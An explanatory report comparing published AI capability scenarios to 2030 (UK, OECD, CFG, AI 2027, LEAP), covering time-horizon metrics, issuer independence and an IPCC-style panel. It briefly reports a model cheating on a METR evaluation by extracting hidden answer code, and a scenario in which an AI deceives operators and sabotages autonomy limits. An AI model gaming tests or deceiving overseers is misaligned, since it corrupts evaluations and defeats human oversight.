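# Maintaining and updating published scenarios of AI capability

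## What a published AI capability scenario is

An AI capability scenario is a coherent account of one way AI could develop, published without a claim that it will develop that way. Governments, international bodies, think tanks and forecasting groups publish these scenarios, usually several at a time and usually ending in 2030. The core of each scenario is its capability trajectory, a description of what AI systems can do at each date. The issuer (the body that publishes the scenario and is responsible for it) tends to build a story around the trajectory, covering jobs, security and relations between states. Civil servants test policies against the story, and other researchers reuse the trajectory.

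People often confuse scenarios with projections and forecasts. A projection extends a measured trend on the assumption that nothing changes. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that anyone can score once the date has passed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, had one of each. The best model then had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a human engineer about five hours. Her projection, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, based on the trend from 2019 to 2025. She suspected that the trend had sped up, so she forecast a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and she wrote that her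 numbers already felt much too conservative.

AI 2027, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in story form. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents start to speed up AI research itself in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Its makers did not present this as their central expectation. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the contributors on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the lead author's median for the decisive acceleration moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had later dates still. The post recommends reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". AI 2027 was intended as a scenario, but it contains enough dates that people score it like a forecast.

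The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, also combines scenarios with forecasts. The institute describes a slow, a moderate and a rapid world for 2030, and asks each panellist to predict what share of the panel will eventually pick each world as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to pick the rapid world and 28% to pick the slow one. The institute first described these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves, and corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. Even if a panellist is nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid world, that doesn't tell you how likely they think that world is.

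The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out likelihoods. Its method is also a fair example of how scenarios are built. For the first set, made in 2023 with over 70 experts, the Office chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The Office checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were inconsistent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and writers turned those into narratives. The 2026 edition (an edition is one dated, fixed version of a set) keeps the method but adds the displacement of workers as a sixth uncertainty. The narratives still include no policy response from the UK government,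 so that a department can add its own policy and explore the effects.

### The main sets and their users

Two other sets of scenarios are meant for the same audience. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, and draws on expert views and the OECD's own capability indicators, which are still in beta. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts its five scenarios by two variables: whether AI-run research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the advanced systems. Each scenario then forks into different endings. In Plateau, for example, a leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out. In the other, it works, rivals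 copy it, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

| Issuer | Scenario set | First published | Latest edition | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | AI 2030 scenarios | April 2025 (written in 2023) | June 2026 | Five narratives, scored on six critical uncertainties |
| OECD | Trajectories to 2030 | By early 2026 | First edition | Four scenarios, tied to capability indicators |
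| CFG | Five futures | July 2025 | First edition | Five storylines with two endings each |
| AI Futures Project | AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model | April 2025 (story); model in use by February 2026 | Updates during 2026 | One dated storyline; a quantitative model of timelines |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP's three scenarios | Survey began June 2025 | Monthly waves, planned through 2028 | Three short descriptions inside a forecasting survey |

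Issuers mention stress-testing more than any other use. A policy team places a draft policy in each future and looks for one where it would fail. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios this way, and suggests that teams ask "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The Office also aims to help departments coordinate. If the health and defence ministries both plan from the same five futures, their plans at least rest on compatible assumptions about AI.

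Researchers also reuse scenarios. The OECD's work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment written for policymakers, and METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that one of its researchers had built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate when AI might take over nearly all AI research. Economic modelling looks less settled. The Government Office for Science warns that automation's effects on productivity and growth are not always linear, and it points to further modelling under way in the government's Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute. An economist who wants to model one of these scenarios needs a capability level, a date, and a separate assumption about how fast firms adopt what is available. The narratives supply the capability level and date more readily than the adoption rate.

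### Time horizon, doubling time and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Every trajectory starts from a baseline, the state of AI that the issuer assumes at the outset. Issuers often base it on a source measure that somebody else runs. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks it at 50% and 80% success on over a hundred software tasks. METR times or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, runs the model on them, and fits a logistic curve of success against length. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the model's chance of completing a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). This is one half when t equals h and falls as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the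 50% horizon.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The Government Office for Science used the 12-hour figure in June to describe the present. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to bracket its ability.

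Later measurements had other problems. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. In one of the added tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

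In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, because a script scores them, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also argues that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR has acknowledged the first point. The second may be less serious than it seems, because if the human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate is unchanged. A bias that grew with task length would be worse, because it would also distort the growth rate.

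Figures from actual work are lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at roughly two to three hours, about eight months after the benchmark figure of 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes that benchmark extrapolations and AI 2027 both greatly overestimate what AI can do on real tasks, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's numbers support him on how capable AI is but are less clear on how fast it is improving. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that modest success rate the task length more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases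 his claim about pace on the 80% success rate, where he finds much slower growth between June and October.

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity, here the horizon, takes to double, calculated by dividing the elapsed time by the number of doublings. MIT Technology Review's figure for METR's plot before the November update, as Newsroom America relays it, is four months, whereas the 2019–2025 trend that Cotra started from works out at a little over six. The result depends heavily on the start date. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings. The Government Office for Science dates the 4 minutes to March 2024, which gives a doubling time of about three months. Timothy Lee attaches the same 4 minutes to GPT-4, released in March 2023, which gives nearly five months. Both dates could be right, since a record can stand for a year. Over two years from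 12 hours, however, the faster rate leads to tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the slower rate to about 420 hours, or ten weeks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into a single score for each model. Individual benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, and combining them puts old and new models on one scale. A model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score badly on it, so the fitting procedure estimates capability and difficulty together. The scale has no natural zero, so *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150.

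Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra equal a little over a year of progress, about the time between their releases.

Even so, a planner can't tell from a score of 166 what the model can do. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and provides curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A single score also hides differences between fields. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where an older rival, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on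 real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI.

### Four properties to look for

The sets in the table do not follow a common standard. The Government Office for Science combined its own futures toolkit with General Morphological Analysis, a technique for working out which combinations of variables can coexist. CFG built a framework of its own, and the OECD uses its own indicators. A capability score of 1 in the British set has no agreed equivalent in any of the others. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these sets therefore has to judge it individually, and four properties bear on that judgement:

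- Independent issue means that the issuer has no stake in one particular future looking likely. A company that raises money on the promise of fast progress has such a stake, and so does a ministry that wants its existing policy to pass the test. Readers will discount the scenario accordingly, even if the work behind it is good.
- Open data means that outsiders can get at the numbers, the code and the exact wording of the questions. They can then recompute a trajectory or find a mistake in it. Readers caught the error in LEAP's reported percentages because they could compare the claim with the question that the panel had answered.
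- Regular updating means that the issuer brings out new editions at a known rhythm, each with a stated evidence cut-off (the date after which it took in no new information). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, make the case from experience. Their International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and by October they had to publish an interim update, because the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had gone from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Old editions need to stay available too, or people who planned from one can't tell what has changed.
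- Usable tools are whatever lets someone adapt a scenario without rebuilding it, such as a summary of the capability trajectory, a workshop guide or a model with adjustable inputs. A team that plans hospital staffing can't do much with a story about the world economy until it has worked out what the story implies for hospitals.

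## Who issues the scenarios and what independence requires

An issuer can be free of one interested party and still lean heavily on another. Four kinds of independence matter for AI scenarios:

- Independence from AI developers means that the issuer earns nothing from AI systems, and that no company's staff decide what goes into the scenario.
- Independence from the government whose policy is to be tested means that the people whom a failed test would embarrass don't write the test.
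- Independence from funders means that nobody who pays for the work can steer the result.
- Independence from other scenario issuers means that a set rests on its own evidence and judgement, so that its agreement with another set tells you something.

None of the main issuers clearly has all four.

### Two public bodies and two non-profits

The Government Office for Science, part of the UK government, is the issuer closest to the policy it wants tested. It produced the 2026 edition with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI systems, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. Below the three project leads, it names six team members, including two from DSIT and one from AISI. DSIT therefore helped set the test, although it may have the most to lose of any ministry from an unflattering result.

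Two safeguards limit the damage to the document's independence. The document is labelled "This is not a statement of policy", so it can describe a misaligned AI system in control of critical infrastructure without making that the government's position. Its narratives also leave out UK policy, so they can't show current policy succeeding.

Some of the text still reads as though a government wrote it. One key finding is that AI will probably come to drive most of the growth in British productivity. This is an odd claim for a document that gives no likelihoods, and it suits a government that wants AI investment. The language about other states is also guarded. The Take-Off narrative describes an AI arms race as tense as the Cold War, but mentions only "wider uncertainty about regional security dynamics in strategically sensitive areas". The document's annex is plainer and names Taiwan as the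 producer of over 90% of the most advanced chips. CFG, which has no diplomatic relations to protect, wrote an ending called Hot War in which an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of computing power. Diplomatic caution may explain the difference, though that is only a guess. Either way, a team that plans for chip shortages will find CFG's version more useful.

The OECD published its scenarios as a working paper with six named authors, and states that nobody should report it as the official view of the organisation or its member countries. This distance from governments lets the authors treat superintelligence by 2030 as a plausible variant, which member governments would hardly have approved line by line. It also means that no institution is responsible for the content, and a minister who says "the OECD expects" something on the basis of this paper is misquoting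 it. Governments still had a say in the drafting. The acknowledgements list nine delegations that gave input, including the UK's, but not what each one asked for, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the comments softened the text.

Developers had little direct influence on either the OECD or CFG. Of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, eight work at universities and one at AISI. CFG invited reviewers from academia, civil society and government, and deliberately excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. This rule applied only to current jobs, so the reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project.

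The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that does not answer to a government ministry. Its leader is a former OpenAI researcher, which probably helps with accuracy because he knows how a laboratory plans its work. He may also have kept some of the laboratory's assumptions, for instance about how much faster research would go if AI did more of it. The group's reputation is also at stake, since it is best known for AI 2027 and rapid AI progress would vindicate that scenario. To its credit, it has openly said that its members' median dates were later than the scenario's.

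Independence from funders is harder to judge. Taxpayers pay for the Government Office for Science and member states pay for the OECD, so for those two it mostly means independence from government. For CFG and the AI Futures Project, a reader would want to know who the largest donors are, what share of the budget each provides, and whether any of them owns part of an AI company or campaigns for particular AI laws. Neither non-profit status nor a ban on industry reviewers establishes any of this. Anyone who needs a funder-independent scenario should treat both organisations as unverified until they have checked the donor lists. The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute, where the panellists' employers matter too because LEAP's numbers come from the panellists.

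### Shared experts, institutes and data

The issuers are least independent of each other. Three of the sets draw on many of the same inputs:

| Shared input | Government Office for Science (2026) | OECD | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizons describe the present state of AI | Time horizons are the starting point for extrapolations to 2030 | A METR benchmark of research tasks tracks the automation of AI research |
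| Epoch AI | Eleven items in the reference list | Data on benchmarks and on the growth of training | Ceiling for the largest training run in 2030; one researcher gave feedback |
| International AI Safety Report | Cited as evidence | Members of the writing team gave input | A main reference on risks |
| Other scenario issuers | Cites the OECD paper | Interviewed a researcher at AISI, a partner in the UK scenarios | Feedback from two OECD authors and two members of the AI Futures Project; computing figures from AI 2027 |

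The OECD scenario paper, the International AI Safety Report and the Government Office for Science's document are linked, so a civil servant who finds a similar range of futures in all three has something closer to one opinion than to three. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. Six of the other eight are also listed as authors in the report's 2025 edition, as is one of the OECD directors who gave the scenario paper its strategic direction. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the full author list. Members of the safety report's writing team then commented on the OECD paper, which fed into the report's 2026 edition. The Government Office for Science cites both the OECD paper and the 2026 edition.

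CFG used AI 2027's estimate of the computing power available to the best-resourced American company as a general upper limit for its own training runs. In CFG's scenarios, the computing power behind the largest run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario, against 3.4 in AI 2027. Because of this shared input, similar training runs in CFG's fastest scenario and AI 2027 are not independent confirmation of either. CFG's team also met regularly with other scenario writers in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group whose members criticise each other's work. These meetings probably improved the scenarios, but they also made them less independent.

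Agreement between scenario sets is much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If k sets estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and the errors of any two sets have correlation ρ, a standard statistical result is that together they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sets. Four sets are worth 1.6 independent sets if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8. The formula is only a guide here, because nobody has measured ρ for AI scenarios and most of these sets offer a range of futures rather than an estimate. Still, it suggests that a fifth set built on METR's data and reviewed by the same people would add very little.

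Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They recommend that several groups keep separate models of AI risk, because estimates deserve more confidence when they converge from different assumptions. The requirement for different assumptions is hard for AI scenarios to meet.

If every issuer starts from METR's time horizons, their baselines are at least comparable, but a mistake in METR's measurements affects every set of scenarios at once. If Witkin is right that the human comparison times come from a small and biased sample, nobody can use the OECD's extrapolations to check the British description of the present.

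Jackson and colleagues add that disagreement between models is also informative, because it shows which assumptions matter most. The OECD considers it plausible that AI will still be at roughly its late-2025 level in 2030. Four months after the OECD paper came out, the Government Office for Science wrote that in its own slowest scenario AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", since companies would keep finding new uses for existing systems. The British team had some newer evidence, but the two bodies otherwise read much the same sources. Most of the difference between their views probably comes from judgement about how a slowdown would unfold, and a policy team that cares about slow futures should examine that judgement first.

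### Projections from AI developers

Developers publish their own expectations, and there is a decent argument for using them, because developers see systems that nobody else has seen. In the British Take-Off scenario, the public only has access to systems about six months behind the frontier. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that lag is one and a half doublings, so an outsider who tests the best public system measures only about 35% of the time horizon of the developer's best in-house system. A scenario that uses this measurement as its baseline is out of date from the start.

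Developers also have records of real work. No outside institute could have collected OpenAI's 2026 figures on how often its agents finish research tasks without help, for example. Those figures were less flattering than the benchmarks, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to publish them.

The argument against AI companies issuing scenarios is their commercial interest. The British scenarios cite a 2025 press report in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the company will have "a legitimate AI researcher by 2028". His statement is a forecast, a product plan and a message to investors, and an outsider can't separate the three. A company that raises money on the promise of rapid progress has a financial reason not to publish a slow scenario.

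The bias can run in both directions. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively. So the same company may want investors to believe it is progressing quickly and regulators to believe its systems are harmless. A reader who discounts everything it publishes by a fixed amount will overcorrect on danger, which the company may already understate.

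Dividing the work between developers and outsiders would help. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to produce a baseline risk model, and outside evaluators to check, challenge and extend it with their own information. The workshop's summary adds that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Participants also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to collect sensitive data, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Under a similar arrangement for scenarios, developers would hand over measurements of unreleased systems and someone else would write the scenarios.

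The Government Office for Science already works a little like this. Its reference list has eleven items from Anthropic, as many as from Epoch AI. But Anthropic chose which documents to publish, so it still decided what evidence readers would have. Workshop participants thought that legal protection for companies that disclose risks early would lead them to release more of the awkward material.

### Proposals for a body like the IPCC

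A more ambitious proposal is a standing international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 to assess the state of climate science. Bommasani describes how the IPCC produces one of its assessment reports:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, using standard forms that cover their publications and field.
2. A bureau of experts picks the authors for their expertise, and balances the group by region, gender, institution and discipline. Authors declare their conflicts of interest at the start.
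3. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on limiting climate change.
4. Each group meets repeatedly and tries to reach agreement by argument. It doesn't vote.
5. Where agreement fails, the authors express their uncertainty in fixed terms that correspond to numerical likelihoods. They can also describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments.
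6. Outside reviewers go through the drafts in several rounds.
7. Governments edit the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.
8. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen it in the UN climate negotiations.

The IPCC assesses models that independent teams have built. An equivalent panel for AI could likewise leave scenario writing to the existing issuers. The Government Office for Science and CFG would continue to publish scenarios, and the panel would compare them, trace the evidence they share and state how much confidence each part deserves. Nobody is currently responsible for that assessment.

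Speed is a problem. The IPCC aims for a report every five years but produced six in its first 37 years, or about one every six. With a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows eightfold in a year. The International AI Safety Report takes less work than an IPCC assessment, but it still takes over a hundred people many months, and its first edition needed an update within the year. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model, should trigger revisions to risk models, and that a fixed calendar alone isn't enough. That would help with the scientific chapters, but it's hard to see how governments could approve text line by line on the same schedule.

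Consensus also tends to exclude extreme outcomes. Bommasani supports the IPCC model but concedes this criticism. Scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so a report that needs agreement may play down the extremes or leave them out. In AI, experts disagree most about those extreme risks. Jackson and colleagues add that governments with an interest in low estimates have been able to pressure the IPCC, and that its reports have historically understated how fast the climate was changing. This is a serious defect for a set of scenarios, which is meant to cover a wide range of outcomes. A committee that needs everyone's consent would struggle to approve a scenario like Take-Off, in which an AI system deceives its operators and sabotages limits on its autonomy.

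The IPCC procedure partly addresses this in its fifth step, where authors can record dissent and alternative readings, though it is less certain that these survive into the summary that ministers read. On balance, a consensus body seems better suited to agreeing on the inputs to scenarios than to producing the scenarios themselves. Bommasani's own examples support this view. One is agreement on which evaluations of AI models are valid and reliable and how much they cost to run, which would benefit every issuer in the table above. The other is agreement on how to set the thresholds at which regulation applies.

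Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to issue the scenarios. It drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024, and he proposes cheap trials there, including a year-round working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys of the researchers before and after the conference. But NeurIPS does badly on the first kind of independence, because many attendees come from industry and the conference depends extensively on AI companies for money. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this in much the same way as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because the conference can't step aside from its sponsors the way a reviewer can step aside from a paper.

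### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN now has a body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When Bommasani wrote, the panel's function was still unclear, and he thought President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized it. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, just before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its 40 members serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A fuller report is due in 2027. The panel published its first report four months after it first met, which is very quick by IPCC standards, but the year's wait for the full version is long enough for three more doublings.

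The preliminary report assesses evidence across seven areas, including advances in AI and their trajectories. In its press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes at length, the panel says that governments can't regulate AI well without evidence, yet conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. This is a strong case for scenarios, which let a government prepare before the evidence is in. It also shows a limit of the panel's own method, which favours findings that are already clear. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two co-chairs, told reporters that it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

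Bengio, the other co-chair, did address extreme outcomes in the press release, saying that science currently can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Cautious scientists can sign a statement like that because it expresses uncertainty without giving a probability. It keeps readers aware of the worst cases, but a planner who wants to know what a catastrophe would look like, or how soon it could come, still has to read Take-Off or AI 2027.

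Formally, the panel is well protected from developers and governments, but keeping it that way will take work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, argues that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Institutions that lose this balance, he argues, lose their authority. The panel is less separate from the other issuers, because Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and advised the OECD on its scenarios. But its other members make it much broader than either of those groups, with scientists from 37 countries by Ressa's count.

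That breadth matters because, as The Standard reports, the panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Britain can ask AISI what a new system does, but a government without such an institute has to rely on what developers publish, on scenarios written for another country's civil service, or on the panel.

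## How a capability trajectory is stated

A government without its own AI institute may have to borrow another country's scenarios, and it can reuse the capability trajectory most directly. But two analysts could build very different models from a trajectory such as "AI will complete month-long software tasks by 2030", because it doesn't precisely define the baseline, unit, success rate, date or conditions.

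Words like "slow" and "rapid" mean little without a baseline. The unit matters because a month of full-time work is about 167 hours, while a calendar month is about 730. The success rate matters too. The OECD reports that GPT-5 could complete 137-minute software tasks half the time, but only 26-minute tasks 80% of the time. That gap is 2.4 doublings, so confusing the two rates shifts a projected date by about 17 months at the OECD's doubling time of seven months.

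Issuers are also imprecise about dates. The OECD extrapolates to mid-2030, LEAP describes the end of 2030, and the Government Office for Science writes "by 2030" in some narratives and "from 2029 onwards" in others. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 between mid-2030 and the end of 2030. Finally, every trajectory depends on conditions, such as no government intervening to slow AI. If a condition fails, the trajectory no longer applies, and later events can't show whether it was right.

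### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD measures AI against human abilities using nine indicators, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Three concern the physical world: vision, the handling of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, problem solving, creativity, social skills, the ability to judge one's own reasoning, and a combined indicator for knowledge, learning and memory. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

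The team first reviewed the research literature and listed open questions, such as whether training models to reason would help outside mathematics and coding. It asked its nine interviewees what AI would reliably achieve by 2030 and where it would still fail. It then wrote four scenarios, and the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed them.

Each scenario comes with possible causes, arguments for and against its plausibility, and a precedent from the history of technology. The precedent for Progress Stalls is the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising at about 500 knots around 1960. For Progress Slows, it is antibiotic discovery, which slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. Progress Continues is paired with Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, and Progress Accelerates with the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster.

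The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Since that may not happen, the OECD adds two variants to each, in which some abilities improve faster or slower than others. In Forgetful AI, for example, systems become more creative but can't retain what they learn after training. The table shows one indicator, problem solving, for all of them. The OECD defines it as multi-step reasoning that includes analysis, prediction and counterfactual thinking, and its baseline score is 2. The last column gives the length of software task that AI completes half the time.

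| Scenario | Problem solving in 2030 | Variants, with their problem-solving scores | Software tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 | AI as a Narrow Tool 3; Simple AI Agents 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 3 | Simple Robots 3; Socially-Limited AI 3 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 4 | Forgetful AI 3; Digital-Only AI 4 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | Artificial General Intelligence 5; Superintelligence above 5 | Over a month |

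A score of 3 appears in three of the four rows, so you can't identify the current scenario from a single indicator. The scale is also too coarse to show improvements of less than one level, so creativity scores 3 in both Progress Stalls and Progress Slows, even though it improves in the second.

The baseline is a bigger problem because the OECD labels its changes "from 2025", but the starting scores describe AI in late 2024, and the team considered evidence up to October 2025. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI levels off soon after 2025, yet its scores in 2030 are the same as in late 2024. The same paper reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Perhaps no ability rose by a full level that year, or nobody rescored the abilities. An economist who uses the Progress Stalls scores should treat them as describing late 2024.

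The OECD gives no probabilities for its scenarios. When it asked nine experts what they expected for 2030, they described performance in line with Progress Slows and Progress Continues. This is weak evidence that those two scenarios are the likely ones, because the group was small and expressed low confidence in its predictions.

### The British axes

The Government Office for Science treats capability as one of several axes in its AI scenarios. The original 2023 set had an axis for each critical uncertainty, with an extreme outcome at each end, and the team cut the resulting 32 combinations to five by elimination and a vote. The 2026 edition has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. A capability score of 1 means that AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended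 ones. A score of 5 means that it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and learns from its mistakes.

Six axes with two extremes each would produce 64 combinations, but the Office describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. In 2026 it updated the axes and rewrote the scenarios to fit them.

The five scenarios contain only three capability trajectories. Slow Burn and Open Frontier score 1 for capability, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy score 3, and Take-Off scores 5. In the lowest trajectory, AI completes tasks that take a person days in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software. In the middle one, it completes tasks in those fields that take a person a month or longer. In the highest, it can pursue goals over any length of time. The shared trajectories are useful for studying jobs. Augmented Growth and Transformation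 Economy have the same AI, but labour displacement scores 2 in the first and 4 in the second, so the difference must come from how firms and governments respond.

Scores are hard to compare across editions because the Office sets them relative to the AI of the day. Even a 1 for capability, it warns, means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Between the two editions, the best model's time horizon rose from about four minutes to 12 hours. If a 1 stood for the same number of doublings beyond the present in both editions, a 1 in the 2026 edition would mean tasks about 180 times as long as a 1 in the earlier edition. The Office doesn't define its scores by time horizon, so this only illustrates how far the baseline has moved.

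The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gave Open Frontier a lower capability score than its closest predecessor, AI Wild West, even though the newer scenario describes more capable AI. The score dropped from 3 to 1 because Open Frontier represents a slowdown. The summary of the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes "moderately capable" systems, while in Open Frontier AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Anyone who plotted the two scores would wrongly conclude that the government now expects weaker AI in this future, so it's safer to compare the written descriptions than the scores.

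The scores also need checking within the 2026 edition. Slow Burn's narrative gives a score of 3 for distribution and model access, but the annex comparing the editions lists a rise from 1 to 2.

Comparing the written descriptions gives a rough match between the British trajectories and other sets. Robots in the lowest British trajectory can do "specific, repetitive tasks that require precision but little adaptability", and LEAP's slow scenario contains the same phrase. In both, AI is as good as a competent human assistant at well-scoped tasks, although LEAP limits this to tasks of an hour or less. The middle and highest British trajectories closely follow the OECD's Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, including some of the wording about robots. By this match, a British 3 for capability corresponds to an OECD 4 for problem solving, though no issuer has endorsed the match.

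### Extrapolating a time horizon

The OECD supplements its scores with an extrapolation, which follows a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the baseline, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. For software engineering, the OECD starts with a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, and varies the formula by scenario. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. In Progress Continues, D stays constant. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10% quicker than the last.

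The OECD repeats this for six other kinds of task, from mathematics to self-driving cars, with doubling times between 2.5 and 20 months. Some results are hard to believe. In the Progress Continues scenario, AI's horizon for using a computer by sight starts at under two minutes but doubles every four months and passes a month by mid-2030. The horizon for software engineering starts 76 times higher but reaches only 24 days. The OECD had less data for the tasks outside software, and this result is a good reason to give those projections less weight.

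The 24-day figure is easy to misread because it counts 24-hour days. From October 2025 to mid-2030 is 56 months, or eight doublings, which turn 137 minutes into 584 hours. In eight-hour working days that is 73 days, well over three months of full-time work. In its narrative, the OECD describes these as tasks that take a person roughly a month and says AI completes them with high reliability, but the extrapolation assumes a 50% success rate. At 80%, the starting point is 26 minutes, and eight doublings lead to 111 hours, or about 14 working days instead of 73.

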